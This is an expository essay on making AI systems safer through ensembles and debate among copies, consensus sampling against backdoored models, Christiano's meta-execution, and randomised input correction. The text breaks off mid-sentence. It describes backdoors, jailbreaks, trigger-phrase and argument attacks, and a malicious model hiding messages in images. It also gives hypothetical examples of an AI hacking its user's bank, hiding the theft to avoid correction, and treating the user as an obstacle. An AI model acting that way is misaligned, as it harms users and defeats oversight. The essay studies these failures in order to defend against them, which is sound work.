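In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found a smaller gain with 17 models that answer questions about images. The table compares the three groups, using the largest of Bugaud's three question sets.

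| Group | Best single model | Simple majority | Weighted vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | not reported | 98.4% |
| Rozza and colleagues, 9 models | 75.0% | 63.0% | 76.9% | 94.3% |
| Bugaud, 17 models | 86.3% | not reported | 86.7% | 95.1% |

### Does family matter?

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models with different origins helps avoid shared errors. Rozza and colleagues found that when both models in a pair answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they had a common lineage and 43.9% of the time if they did not. Only ten pairs had a common lineage, and none of the models had more than three billion parameters.

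Bugaud found that family did matter, with the correlation between two models' scores on each question averaging 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Bugaud looked at whether models succeed on the same questions, while Rozza and colleagues looked at whether their wrong answers match. The models Bugaud tested also included three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, which would be expected to behave much alike despite their different additional training.

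Both studies found substantial correlation between unrelated models. Applying the formula for the effective number of votes to the average correlation among Bugaud's 17 models gives the equivalent of fewer than two independent models. Bugaud's own estimate, from a formula that uses the whole pattern of correlations, is 2.9.

Giving each family a single vote did not solve the problem, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It produced the right answer on 26% of the questions that the best model had got right and the majority had got wrong, but those were only 2.5% of all questions. On the much larger group that both had got right, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points because weak families gained influence. Giving stronger families more weight improved overall accuracy by about half a point, but reduced it on a set of questions that required reading text in images.

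### Different instructions for the same model

Changing the instructions is much easier than finding another model. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve olympiad-level mathematics problems. The system used gpt-oss-120b to attempt each of 50 problems eight times, then took a weighted vote. Normally, all eight attempts used the same instructions, but in the mixed versions some were told to start with small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it.

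The three mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. The ordinary system averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The differences are too small to support Nitarach's conclusion that greater variety made the system worse, especially as each mixture ran only once, but they suggest that any benefit was small. Each alternative strategy did slightly worse on average than the original instructions when used for all eight attempts, so mixing them in may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

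Nitarach also argues that random sampling had already made the attempts independent, because the estimated correlations between them were negative. But the formula for those estimates gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem that some but not all of N attempts get right. With eight attempts, the result is −0.14 whether one attempt was right or seven were. The estimates are computed separately for each problem, so they can't reflect the variation in difficulty between problems that makes copies fail together.

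Varying the wording should help when a failure depends on the wording. Suppose a model always fails with 30% of a question's possible wordings and always succeeds with the rest. If all the copies receive the same randomly chosen wording, the vote fails 30% of the time, however many copies there are. If each copy receives its own randomly chosen wording, a majority of three fails 21.6% of the time and a majority of 25 only about 2%. But if the model fails with 70% of the wordings, varying them across 25 copies raises the vote's failure rate from 70% to about 98%. In this example, varying the wording helps if f(x), averaged over the wordings, is below one half, and hurts if it is above.

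Real models seem to have some failures that depend on the prompt and others that persist across prompts. In Ding's study, shuffling the answer options often changed GPT-4.1's majority answer, but the model failed on some questions with every student's prompt. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that changing the prompt or the sampling temperature did not fix a lack of variety in one model's outputs. None of these studies directly compares a vote among copies given the same prompt with a vote among copies given paraphrases of it.

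### When copies debate

The discussion in Christiano's scheme could spread mistakes as well as correct them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested how debate affects three open-weight models with roughly eight to ten billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each question separately, then read one another's replies and revised their answers over three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing the others' replies.

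For two of the models, debate raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the initial vote. The gain for the third was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after separate reconsideration.

The researchers also ran twelve-round debates on a subset of the questions. Where the copies had initially disagreed, 94–99% of debating groups ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% of control groups. Three debating copies were worth 1.02–1.07 independent votes, while three that had reconsidered separately were worth 1.70–2.10. These figures correspond to a correlation in whether each copy was right of at least 0.90 for the debating copies and at most 0.38 for the others.

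High correlation after a debate can be harmless. If two copies convince a third copy of the right answer, the effective number of votes falls even though all three are right. The small gains in accuracy show that the debates did some good. But a user can no longer treat agreement as evidence from separate sources, and when the answer is wrong, there is less likely to be a dissenting vote that would prompt someone to check it.

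Much of the agreement came from the majority winning over the minority. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. The copies also seemed to decide quickly. Batra and colleagues took copies that were going to change their answers and made them answer just after reading the others' replies, before they had written any reasoning. These copies already gave their eventual answer 49–65% of the time, compared with 13–35% in the control condition. The reasoning that a copy writes after reading the others may therefore often justify a choice it has already made.

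In one of the models, however, 69% of the replies' influence on other copies came from their arguments, and the rest from their stated answers. This could allow the kind of correction that Christiano hoped for, but a persuasive bad argument can spread in the same way. A system could record each copy's vote both before and after the discussion, so that the initial disagreement isn't lost.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

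*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that suits open-ended tasks, such as Christiano's example with 99 good answers. Instead of counting matching replies, the method compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same reply. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to write any given text, even if another model wrote it. A reply that several models could easily have produced is less likely to be the work of a single bad model.

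Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to a reply can expose things that are invisible in the reply. For example, a malicious model can hide a message in an image so well that no inspection of the image can reveal it, but that model assigns the image a much higher probability than the other models do.

The algorithm uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It works in rounds:

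1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a reply, y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If the algorithm rejects y, start another round. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign a reply probabilities of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, the two lowest probabilities average 0.0025 and all three average 0.003. The algorithm divides the first average by the second, so it accepts the reply 83% of the time. If the malicious model assigns a reply a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it only about once in 100,000 times.

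The guarantee follows from a short calculation. The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s lowest probabilities. For each unsafe reply, that average is no higher than the average over any s models, including the s safest. A model's risk is its total probability of producing an unsafe reply. Adding over all unsafe replies therefore shows that the chance of producing one in a single round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, it is at most R times that average. The argument holds for any set of unsafe replies, so nobody has to define which replies are unsafe.

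The algorithm's chance of answering depends on the overlap, Z. This is the sum, over all possible replies, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each reply. Each round produces an answer with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. When it does answer, the answer is unsafe with probability at most the average risk of the s safest models divided by Z. The table shows both effects for R = 20.

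| Overlap Z | Chance of giving no answer | Upper limit on the risk of an answer, relative to the s safest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 5 times |
| 0.05 | 36% | 20 times |
| 0.01 | 82% | 100 times |

Low overlap is a serious practical problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and long replies make this worse because small differences in the probability of each word multiply. If one model gives each word of a 200-word reply a probability 5% lower than another model does, it gives the whole reply a probability about 28,000 times lower.

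The guarantee also differs from the goal of reliability amplification. It limits the damage that a bad minority of models can do, but it doesn't ensure a lower risk than that of the s safest models. The algorithm has no effect when all k models are copies of one model and receive the same prompt. Every copy then assigns the same probability, p(y), to a given reply y, so the average of the s lowest probabilities and the average of all k are both p(y). Their ratio is 1, so the algorithm accepts the first reply it draws, and the output has the same distribution as a single call.

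Consensus sampling among identical copies of a model doesn't help even with noise failures. If a model drops a digit from an account number in one call out of a hundred, a majority vote among three copies will usually correct the mistake. Consensus sampling won't, because every copy assigns the faulty reply the same 1% probability. The method needs voters that assign different probabilities to the same reply, which in practice means different models or perhaps copies with different prompts.

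Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone plants in a model during training, so that a particular trigger makes it misbehave. To defeat consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. If every model in the group is likely to give an unsafe reply to the same prompt, consensus sampling is likely to give one too.

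*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. It points out that abstaining makes the original method less useful, and that malicious models can get good replies rejected by assigning them very low probabilities. After R rejections, the new version returns to the rejected replies that came closest to acceptance and chooses one using the higher probabilities that the original method ignores. The paper reports that this made the system more robust and more useful in experiments.

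Answering every time adds a term to the risk, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that a reply chosen this way is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks quickly as R grows, but when there is little overlap, R has to be very large for that to hold. If Z is 0.01 and R is 20, the system falls back on a rejected reply 82% of the time. Reducing that rate to one in a million would take about 1,375 rounds, and the original limit on the risk would then be 1,375 times the average risk of the safe models.

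## How is splitting an input supposed to keep every copy from seeing an exploit?

Votes, debates and mixed groups of models all give every voter the same input, so a prompt that exploits one voter may well exploit the rest. Christiano proposed a scheme he called meta-execution, in which no copy gets the whole input. Each copy handles one small piece of the work, and the composite system assembles an answer from the pieces. An exploit should then fail if it works only when a single copy reads all of it.

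### Fixing weaknesses that nobody has found

Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a model stop behaving cooperatively. He hoped to make attacks harder to find with each round of training. Suppose an attacker needs 10^8 tries to find an attack on one copy and ten times as many to find one on the composite system. If distillation preserves that gain and every round repeats it, the attacker needs 10^20 tries after twelve rounds. At a billion tries per second, the search would take about 3,000 years.

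Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, knew of only two ways to secure a computer system. Its designers can prove it secure or find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof needs a formal definition of what the system must never do, which is hard to write for something as vague as bad behaviour. Searching for weaknesses fails if the attacker is even slightly cleverer than the people searching. Christiano wanted protection against attackers as capable as the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power, so he needed a way to make weaknesses harder to exploit without having to find them.

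### Messages and pointers

The basic unit of meta-execution is a message, which consists of text and pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [red], that stands for another message or for a copy of the model. A copy that receives the question "Is [red] larger than [blue]?" can read those words, but it has to open [red] and [blue] to see what they contain. Messages can point to other messages, which can contain pointers of their own, so together they can represent an object of any size, although each copy sees only a few of them.

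The system starts with one question: what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]? The state is the system's memory, and the input might be a user's request. The copy that receives this question can do four things:

- open a pointer and read the message behind it
- start a new copy
- send a message to a copy and read its reply
- finish by writing a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question.

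Messages never change. If one copy asks another to sort a list, it gets back a pointer to a new list, and the original stays as it was. Copies don't change either. When copy A answers a question, the software keeps A and also creates A′, which remembers the exchange, so other copies can put their next question to either one. Christiano made messages fixed because a copy that could alter a shared message would need to know who else relied on it and for what purpose. With fixed messages, a copy only has to give an accurate and helpful answer to the question it received. Fixed messages also prevent a corrupted copy from tampering with the original input or other copies' earlier work, though it can still send a bad reply.

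A budget keeps the questions from multiplying forever. The first copy might start with a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks for help must give the helper part of its budget. The helper can return whatever it doesn't use. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to explain why it needs more.

The software also extracts the final answer in small pieces. It requests the first character, then the rest of the string, and so on. To identify a character, it requests the character's numerical code, then uses yes-or-no questions about that number, such as whether it is zero or whether it is even. If a copy replies with anything other than yes or no, the software can repeat the question.

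### One sentence in pieces

Christiano sketched how copies might work out the meaning of a sentence that none of them reads. Applied to "Ann is not playing solitaire", his procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A copy receives the question "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [1]?" Without opening [1], it considers every way of dividing the list in two. A five-word sentence has four. For each division, it asks other copies what the two parts could mean and how plausible each meaning is.
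2. For the division after the first word, one copy opens a list that contains only "Ann" and replies that it probably refers to a person with that name.
3. Other copies divide the remaining words in the same way. One sees "not" and replies that it reverses the property described next. Another sees "solitaire" and replies that it is a card game for one player.
4. Further copies combine these replies in pairs. One learns that a phrase describes performing an action, [2], and that the word before it reverses a property. It replies "does not satisfy the property [3]", where [3] points to "is currently performing the action [2]".
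5. The first copy compares the candidate meanings from all four divisions and chooses the most plausible, "the assertion that [4] satisfies the property [5]".

The pointers now hold the meaning of the sentence, and no copy has read "not playing solitaire" as a phrase.

Dai suggested a harder test, a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's procedure reached the literal meaning, but he wasn't sure it would find the subtler reading Dai had in mind, that the children tended not to be able to sit still. An English speaker can notice both readings without knowing how, but the system might need to search a large database for similar uses of the words to find the subtler one.

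The procedure is also slow, because a twenty-word sentence can be divided in two repeatedly, down to single words, in about 1.8 billion ways. Storing answers would avoid much of the repetition, since the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, but each run may have several meanings that the copies have to compare.

### A magic phrase

Christiano tested the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In one, a model fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". He made this harder by supposing that the model fails if it even thinks of the phrase. If it reads the sentence one letter at a time and gets as far as "not playing so", it may guess the ending and fail before reading the rest. Holding back part of the phrase is therefore not enough to protect the model.

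In meta-execution, an attacker can put the phrase in the input but can't control how copies word their messages to one another. A copy reporting what Ann is doing might write that she isn't in the middle of a one-player card game. If copies vary their wording at random, the attacker has to create a situation in which some copy will probably still produce the phrase. Christiano expected this to be much harder than typing the phrase.

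A copy may still produce the phrase by chance. If one message in a million contains it, a computation of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including it. Voting can reduce such random failures.

Splitting an input works only when the phrase that triggers the failure is unusual. If a model fails whenever it sees "one more", its copies will constantly write those words themselves. Christiano thought a designer could reasonably give up on a model that starts out so insecure.

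Copies can split an input in stages, breaking a thousand-word message into sentences in one round and sentences into words in another, with distillation in between, so that each task is smaller and can be done more carefully.

### Arguments that persuade at every level

It is harder to protect the copies from a bad argument than from a harmful phrase, because one of them eventually has to evaluate the argument. Christiano imagined a model that judges people's arguments reasonably well but has to judge arguments from something much more intelligent. Some of those arguments might convince it of almost anything.

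His remedy is to have copies judge the structure of the argument without reading its contents. For example, an argument might say that all nurses are professionals and some professionals are badly paid, so some nurses are badly paid. The conclusion is believable, so a reader may not notice that it doesn't follow. A copy that receives only the form (all [a] are [b], some [b] are [c], so some [a] are [c]) can't be distracted by beliefs about nurses. It can substitute cats, animals and dogs for the letters and see that the form is invalid, because the premises are true but no cats are dogs.

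Few real arguments can be judged so completely by their form. Christiano believed that people can find at least slightly abstract ways of evaluating arguments that are more accurate than relying directly on intuition, but he thought this needed to be tested experimentally.

He also proposed a test for whether an argument is unreasonably persuasive. After the argument convinces one copy, another copy examines an abstract record of how that happened, with steps such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]". If fully understanding the process shows that the first copy shouldn't have been convinced, something was wrong with the evaluation.

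An attacker might get around this with an argument that convinces the first copy, the copy that reviews its reasoning, and so on at every level of review. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, security amplification has a limit, because finding an attack is never harder than finding the fixed point, however many rounds a designer adds.

A faulty rule of reasoning could produce a fixed point that is plainly wrong, though Christiano had trouble imagining a plausible one. If an argument still convinces people who fully understand how it convinced them, they may be right to accept it. But suppose a model believes that if A implies B, and B is true, then A must be true. Replacing A and B with pointers hides the subject of the argument but leaves the rule intact. Every copy that reviews the reasoning has the same weights, so it will probably accept the same rule.

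The third weakness is a broken intuition. People make some judgements within seconds and can't explain them or break them into smaller steps. Most of these judgements may be sound, but a few are badly unreliable. In Christiano's example, a person panics when considering a thought experiment about torture in a simulated world and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could construct a problem whose solution depends on that judgement.

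A composite system can't split the intuition, but it can change the reasoning around it. For instance, it might pose the question in several forms or look for a way to reach the conclusion without the intuition. Christiano argued that if an intuition survives every such test, it isn't clear why anyone should call it a vulnerability. That reply has the same weakness as his reply about fixed points. The same model runs every test, so the tests may miss any mistake that its copies share.

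Meta-execution is easy to try with people instead of copies, and Christiano spent part of a summer trying this in a programming project called dwimmer. The experience made him more optimistic about these claims, though he was unsure whether the method was practical for automating programming.

### The complexity argument

In 2018, Christiano tried to formalize the idea. He calls anything someone can ask over a text channel a query. Suppose we can measure a query's complexity, and a group can answer any query by splitting it into less complex ones until it reaches foundational queries, which are too simple to split. Let k⁰ be the complexity of these foundational queries and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy.

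The plan depends on kᴬ being greater than k⁰. If it is, the group can split any query of complexity kᴬ or more until all the pieces fall below kᴬ. No piece is then complex enough to be an attack, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. Repeatedly building groups out of such groups should keep raising the threshold until no attacker can find an attack that is complex enough.

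Christiano measured complexity by how unlikely someone is to come up with a query at random. In his thought experiment, a person picks one of many harmless methods for generating queries, such as typing random characters or asking about an event in their own life. Half the time, the person generates some other query, begins to answer it, and picks one of the subqueries that arise. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces query Q, the complexity of Q is

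k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A query that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. By this measure, a common question is simple even if it is hard to answer.

Suppose a copy answers Q by asking N subqueries, one of which is Q′. The random process can produce Q′ by first choosing any query that leads to it. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all such queries, then

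µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The 2 is there because the process looks for a subquery only half the time, and the N because it has N subqueries to choose from. This guarantees that Q′ is simpler than Q if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets.

With 16 subqueries, that fraction is 1 in 32, so someone who saw only Q′ would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that it came from Q. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits about the original query. With a thousand subqueries, each would have to leave out about 11 bits.

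Pointers make this possible. "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" and "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" can both lead to the subquery "When did [a] happen?", which contains little information about the original question. If a hundred equally probable queries lead to the same subquery and each has 16 subqueries, the shared subquery is at least 100/32 (about three) times as probable as any one of those queries. If only ten queries lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction in complexity. Christiano considered the formula pessimistic, partly because the random process may also produce a simple subquery directly.

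### Testing a hundred million queries

The argument also needs the simple queries to be safe, and people can test that. Christiano calculated that someone who writes a query every 30 seconds during a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He thought that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If the figure is 50, a year of work by ten people could match a test of 100 million random queries.

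If 100 million random queries contained no attack, testers could be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 100 million of the queries the random process generates. But the queries inside a real system won't come from that process, especially if an attacker has shaped the input. Christiano therefore extended his definition to cover any distribution of queries, η. The complexity of η is the maximum of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q.

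If that complexity is k bits, no query is more than 2^k times as common in the system as in the random process, and the same limit applies to all attacks combined. The chance that a query in the system is an attack is therefore at most about 3 in 100,000 at 10 bits and about 3% at 20 bits. By 25 bits the limit reaches 100%, so the test guarantees nothing.

The calculation assumes that testers recognise an attack whenever they try one. But if an attack works only one time in ten, testers who try it once will usually miss it.

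Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10^8 queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know where between those sizes attacks would begin to appear. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 two-word phrases and 10^28 seven-word phrases, so even 10^30 is small compared with the number of possible prompts of ordinary length.

He based this judgement on a thoughtful person who had been warned about every known problem. Trained models may be easier to attack than such a person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that no machine-learning system its authors knew of had withstood a well-resourced attack while performing a non-trivial task.

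Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was wrong and expected someone to find a better one. He thought it would be important to split queries so that the links between questions and subquestions form a small-set expander, a network in which every small group of points has many connections to points outside it. A small set of subquestions would then connect to a wide range of questions, which should make it hard to work backwards from the subquestions to the questions. He left the analysis to anyone interested.

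### Skills that don't come apart

People can do many things that they can't break into steps. Dai's example was translation. A translator who has absorbed thousands of French sentences and their English equivalents may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and translating it. If no copy is allowed to read the whole sentence, no copy can translate this way.

Christiano accepted the loss and proposed continuing to split tasks anyway, even if the system eventually knows no French and can only recommend consulting a dictionary. This in effect replaces the original human overseer, whose judgement the system draws on, with one who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. A table of the overseer's responses to those queries would do equally well, so the plan works only if enough lookups in a fixed table can produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning.

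This restriction is easy to miss because Christiano's plan is often described with an overseer who can study a problem for up to a day. That overseer can use common sense and skills that people can't put into words, but can also read a whole attack. The restricted overseer gains security by giving up those skills, so a designer can't count on both advantages.

Christiano offered some evidence that perception can be split. In three rounds of a game, two debaters tried to convince a judge of what an image showed. A debater might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then describe the lines that form an ear, and so on down to a single pixel that the judge could inspect. He concluded that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could run the same chain of claims in reverse to classify an image. Three rounds are very little evidence, and the debaters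 could see the whole image when they chose their claims.

For translation, Christiano suggested that copies could work out the possible meanings of a phrase from its grammar and from examples in a database. Dai replied that the system would then have to learn linguistics, which might be harder for machine learning than learning to translate. If so, a secure system built this way would lag behind ordinary ones. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on his method.

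Dai's more serious concern was that helpfulness may depend on the same kind of unspoken knowledge. To follow an instruction well, a person has to notice ambiguity, guess what the speaker would object to, and weigh the request against the speaker's other interests. Copies that see only fragments might take everything literally without realising that they had misunderstood. They could try to learn these skills from people outside the system, but long conversations with those people may contain an attack, and fragments would leave out much of the knowledge.

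Dai's example was a system that hacks into its user's bank after the user asks it to make some money. Christiano called this a failure of competence, not corrigibility, because the system didn't know the user would object. It would be incorrigible if it hid the theft to avoid correction. He hoped to start with copies that reliably avoid such concealment, and to let their understanding of people improve as amplification continued. Dai later said he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano's meaning limits what the scheme can promise, because a system can meet his standard and still make serious mistakes about what people want.

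### Errors that splitting adds

Meta-execution resembles programming, and Dai pointed out that programmers make mistakes when they divide a task. If copies split a request badly, they may create a weakness that the original model didn't have.

Such mistakes can be hard to find. When translation software goes wrong, a programmer can spot an intermediate result that makes no sense and trace the fault from there. Copies that see only fragments can't judge intermediate results that way. Another participant in the discussion suggested working backwards from a corrected final answer, asking at each step which change to a reply would have produced the right result. But several changes might do so, and the tree of questions could be enormous.

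Rerunning the task with different random draws helps if a copy made a chance error. But Dai asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about something. Every human overseer would then make the same mistake, and so would every copy trained to imitate them.

A large tree, like a long chain of calls, also has more places to fail. If each query leads to 16 others, a tree four levels deep involves about 70,000 queries. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the reply to one bad subquestion could "infect" the rest of the tree. It also argues, more optimistically, that a well-meaning copy has an incentive to avoid questions that are likely to make it fail. This is a theoretical argument, not a test of split inputs. Defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) offer more practical evidence.

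A group of copies may behave badly even if each copy behaves well. Christiano gave the example of a system that asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions seem innocent. But a copy that answers the second by searching for whatever best serves the description may treat the user as an obstacle, since the user could interfere. Christiano preferred to ask what the system should do, given that the description is its best guess about what the user values. That wording allows for the guess being wrong and for the user correcting it. Whoever splits the task must already understand the danger to choose that wording.

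### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

In a March 2018 critique of Christiano's plan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, compared the system to John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole may answer questions in Chinese although the man understands none of it. Similarly, a system of decent copies might do something terrible because none of them knows what the whole is doing. Splitting an input makes this worse by design, because the limits that keep a copy from seeing an attack also keep it from seeing what its work is for, so it can't object.

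Yudkowsky asked how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses fairly advanced calculus. In his example, each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops. He could see how these copies might carry out the steps of a program that understands calculus, but then the reasoning would come from the program, and the copies' good intentions would have no influence on it.

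Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong goal. He hoped to start with weak copies that don't do this, and to combine them in ways that add capability without causing the whole to do so. He agreed that if the copies did implement a harmful search, the plan would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the dispute was about how far people can break down intellectual work, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

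Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. He didn't explain why, but his other writing suggests two possible reasons. Splitting tasks discards skills that the system may need, and well-behaved copies can still assemble a harmful search by accident. Either problem would call for something besides splitting, such as a safe way to use outside knowledge or a better theory of which questions copies should ask.

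In 2018, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that amplification, if it worked well, would rest on an explicit core of reasoning, a small set of basic questions and answers that people understand. Otherwise, it would use a messier core learned from people. Nobody had identified an explicit core. The proposal later attracted little discussion, and one reader who searched the forum LessWrong found a single passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

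### What distillation can undo

Distillation removes one of the main protections of meta-execution. The composite system splits an attack across many calls, but the student trained to imitate it reads the whole input in one call. The student stays safe only if it has learned to respond as the composite system would.

A student model trained to match its teacher may not learn to do so on rare inputs. If an attack occurs once in a billion training questions, a set of a million will almost certainly not include it, so the student can match its teacher on the whole set and still fail when the attack appears. Training may also give the student weaknesses that neither the teacher nor any person had, just as image classifiers can misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to notice.

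Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to transmit hidden radio signals. A student that gives the right answers could likewise have learned something unwanted that the test questions don't reveal. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this, but Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He wanted a stronger composite system to inspect the student's internal workings during training, along with methods that search for the student's worst behaviour or prove limits on it. He considered both problems hard but not hopeless.

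Programs that play the board game Go show that repeated amplification and distillation can produce a superhuman player with serious weaknesses. These programs use a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, then train the network on what the search finds. Christiano had offered one of them, AlphaGo, as a model for his plan. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, another Go program that plays better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent was a much weaker player overall, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack could still succeed when the search was far deeper than superhuman play requires. KataGo always takes the whole board as input, so the result doesn't show whether splitting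 an input would have helped.

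## Where has splitting or randomising inputs been shown to protect a system?

The strongest evidence that splitting can work comes from outside Christiano's plan. For certain mathematical functions, there is a proof that randomising the input lets a program answer correctly even where it would otherwise always fail. Nobody has such a proof for language models in general. But splitting has protected systems that read documents, as long as the attacker controls only a few of the documents, and systems that act for a user, as long as the user's own request is harmless.

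### Correcting a program with its own answers

Suppose a program should multiply any whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and return the last two digits. It is correct for every input except 36, which it always gets wrong. Running it on 36 many times and taking a majority vote won't help, because every run will be wrong.

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, described a way around such failures. Suppose a program that should multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits fails on 36. The user picks a random number r from 0 to 99, runs the program on 36 + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first, keeping only the last two digits at every stage. If r is 21, the program runs on 57 and 21 instead of 36, and returns 99 and 47. The difference is 52, which matches the last two digits of 7 × 36 = 252.

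The method needs a linear function g, meaning that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r). Subtracting g(r) from g(x + r) then leaves g(x). In the example, a trial goes wrong only if r is 36 or 0, which is 2 choices in 100. More generally, if r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r, whatever x is. If the program fails on a fraction ε of its inputs, r and x + r each have probability ε of being a failing input, so the trial fails with probability at most 2ε. In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2012) proves this bound for functions of bit strings. The bound holds for every x, including those on which the program always fails.

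Each trial uses a fresh r, so the trials fail independently and a majority vote reduces the error rate. If ε is 1%, a majority of three trials fails at most about once in 845 times, and a majority of nine at most about once in 2.7 million. The original program always failed on one input (f(x) = 1) and never on the rest (f(x) = 0). The randomised version fails with probability at most 0.02 on every input, so its failures are noise failures, and adding trials to the vote can bring the error rate as close to zero as needed.

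Random self-reducibility makes this possible, as Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The answer for x must be easy to calculate from the answers for other inputs, and each of those inputs, taken alone, must be random regardless of x. An attacker who chooses x then cannot influence any single input that the program receives. Christiano's formula for meta-execution required each subquery to leave out a few bits of information about the original query, whereas x + r leaves out all the information about x.

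Multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials has this property, and so do polynomial functions of low degree. For a polynomial of degree d, each trial needs d + 1 calls, so the upper bound on a trial's failure rate rises to (d + 1)ε. If ε is 1%, the bound is 11% for degree ten and 51% for degree fifty, at which point a vote may no longer help.

The user also needs to know that the program is right on most inputs. Comparing it with a second program is risky because, as Warmbrand warns, both may contain the same mistake. Instead, the user can pick random pairs x and y and check whether the program's results for x and y add up to its result for x + y. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* show that if a fraction δ of pairs fail and δ is below 1/16, the program matches some linear function on all but a fraction 2δ of inputs. A second check confirms that this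 is the right linear function, since a program that multiplied by 8 would also pass the first check. Some limit on δ is needed, because the notes describe a program that fails for only two pairs in nine yet disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs.

Few tasks have this much structure. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, a self-correctable problem that is intractable in the worst case is also intractable on average. Such a problem therefore can't have a few very hard inputs among many easy ones, but questions in ordinary language plainly do. Nobody knows how to add random text to a contract, ask a model whether the result is fair, and then remove the added text's effect from the answer.

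### Adding noise to an image

Randomised smoothing uses a weaker kind of structure: very similar inputs usually have the same correct answer. It protects image classifiers against small changes an attacker makes to a picture. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. An attacker may find a picture that the classifier always gets wrong. If the classifier gets most nearby pictures right, the noise turns this input-driven failure into a noise failure.

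Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to calculate a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the result. Suppose a share p of noisy copies, more than half, receive the winning class, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Moving the picture a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The winning class must therefore keep a share of at least

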